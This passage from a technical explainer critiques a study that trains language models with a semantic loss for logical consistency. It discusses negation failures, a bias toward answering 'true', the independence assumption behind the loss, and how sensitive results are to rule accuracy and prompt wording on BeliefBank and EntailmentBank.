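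A more likely explanation is that the model ignored the word "not". It would then call both "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" true, and both "an albatross is a fish" and "an albatross is not a fish" false. Its training rules contained no negated statements, so training did not correct this. Newer models have similar trouble. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that they repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases when a question was negated, for example by naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain.

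A bias towards "true" may still matter outside BeliefBank. The implication version answered "yes" to 2,557 of the EntailmentBank statements and "no" to none. Calanzone and colleagues report that it satisfied 98% of the implications there, but a model that answers "yes" to everything would satisfy all of them. The test contains no false statements, so it can't distinguish knowledge from a tendency to answer "yes".

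The negation rule alone did not improve F1 because it contains no facts. A model can satisfy it by calling every ordinary statement false and every negated one true. The combined version includes facts that rule this out. It also balances the training labels much better, because when an antecedent is labelled false, its negation is labelled true. F1 was lower than with implications alone (0.75 against 0.98), which Calanzone and colleagues regard as a normal trade-off when training for several goals at once. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, where the combined rules raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.73 and negation self-consistency from 0.42 to 0.80.

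### Macaw's score on antecedents

Macaw's results are harder to explain by a tendency to say "true". After training with the semantic loss, it had an F1 of 0.79 on the T1 test facts. Only about 2% of those facts are true, so a model that always said "true" would score 0.04. Macaw could only reach 0.79 if at least 65% of its "true" answers were right and it found at least 65% of the true facts.

Macaw's F1 of 0.98 on T2 is also well above the 0.52 it would get by always answering "true" if 35% of those facts are true. It had therefore learned to separate true statements from false ones about animals and plants that weren't in its training set. Calanzone and colleagues don't report negation scores for Macaw, so it may have ignored "not", as Llama 2 did.

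### Treating the answers as independent

The semantic loss multiplies the probabilities of separate answers, as if they were independent once the model has processed the questions. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that this assumption makes models overconfident. Vergari, a co-author, also worked on the Macaw experiments.

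Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lights can't both be on. A model that can't see which light is on should be able to give each a probability of one half and "both on" a probability of zero. If it treats the two lights as independent, it gives "both on" a probability of one quarter. The loss then reaches zero only when the model is certain that one particular light is off, even though it has no evidence for that.

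An implication has the same problem. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to an unfamiliar plant being a mortal flower and 0.5 to it being neither a flower nor mortal. These probabilities respect the rule that flowers are mortal. But the loss is calculated from the separate probabilities of "flower" and "mortal", which are both 0.5, so it is 0.29. It falls to zero only if the probability of "flower" becomes 0 or the probability of "mortal" becomes 1. This could distort the probabilities that researchers need to choose a decision threshold.

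Van Krieken and colleagues also prove that, with independent answers, the loss has a simple bowl shape only if the rule amounts to a list of statements with fixed labels. Fixing the antecedent turns an implication into such a list, so their objection has little force against that version. But it does apply to the negation rule, which has two separate solutions: the statement is true and its negation false, or the reverse. At probabilities of 0.5, the rule doesn't push the model towards either solution, so the model's other tendencies determine which one it settles on.

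Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute the diagnosis and blame the overconfidence on leaving out negative examples, which are inputs known to break the rule. They built the traffic light from pairs of handwritten digits, with a one for "on" and a zero for "off", and trained the networks only on whether each pair obeyed the rule. The networks learned to read the individual digits almost perfectly when the training data included both pairs that obeyed the rule and pairs that broke it. With only pairs that obeyed the rule, they answered "both off" for every input, including pairs in which both lights were on.

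In that second result, a logical rule produced the all-false answer even though the labels of individual statements were balanced. The researchers also reduced the imbalance in the successful networks' training data by oversampling the rule-breaking pairs, which would otherwise have been only a quarter of the data.

BeliefBank has no negative examples of this kind. Its labels were derived from the rules, so no daffodil should be labelled a flower but not mortal. Training has to use antecedents known to be true instead. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires add that the criticism does not apply to a semantic loss used alongside an ordinary supervised loss, which is how Xu and colleagues first proposed it.

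### Rules, labels and prompts

The method can only be as accurate as its rules. Calanzone and colleagues use the example that an albatross can fly if it is a bird. If that rule were applied to all birds, it would label "a penguin can fly" true, and penguins are among the test entities. Calanzone and colleagues warn that incorrect or inconsistent rules can damage both consistency and fluency.

The BeliefBank test may hide such damage, because many of its labels come from the same rules. If a rule has an exception, the label it produces there is wrong, and a model scores higher by repeating the mistake than by answering correctly. The F1 of 0.98 on T2 therefore measures agreement with the rules as well as knowledge of animals and plants. Checking the labels for a sample of the consequents by hand would show how much this affects the score.

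Researchers also need correct labels for some antecedents, including enough true ones. Rules can derive more labels from these but can't replace them. If a training set had no true antecedents, every implication would only train the model to keep its antecedent false.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the rules. Llama 2 trained with two pairs of labels, apparently "true"/"false" and "yes"/"no", and the results for the negation rule differ sharply between these and the other two pairs:

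| Labels | Negation rule: F1 | Negation rule: self-consistency | All combined: F1 | All combined: self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "true" / "false" | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| "yes" / "no" | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| "correct" / "incorrect" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| "right" / "wrong" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The average of 0.48 for the negation rule therefore combines two near-perfect scores with two complete failures. The combined version was much more stable on BeliefBank, but not on EntailmentBank, where it rejected 18% of the statements when asked for "yes" or "no" and 67% when asked for "true" or "false". The untrained model had rejected 66% when asked for "true" or "false", so training had not reduced rejections with that wording.

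A model's accuracy can also depend on how a negation is phrased. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy changed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was written with a prefix, such as "un-", or with the word "not". Calanzone and colleagues generated their negated statements from templates, so a model that handles those templates may still fail on other phrasings.

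A simpler baseline would show how much the semantic loss contributes. Researchers could apply the rules to the T1 labels, add the resulting consequents to the training set, and use ordinary cross-entropy with each label repeated as often as it appears in the constraints. For implications with a fixed antecedent, the two losses are the same, so this should reproduce Macaw's result without circuits. Training on the derived labels without the repeats would separate the effect of the new labels from the effects of the weighting and extra updates that repetition introduces. The semantic loss is more useful when a rule allows several answers, for example when the antecedent has no label.
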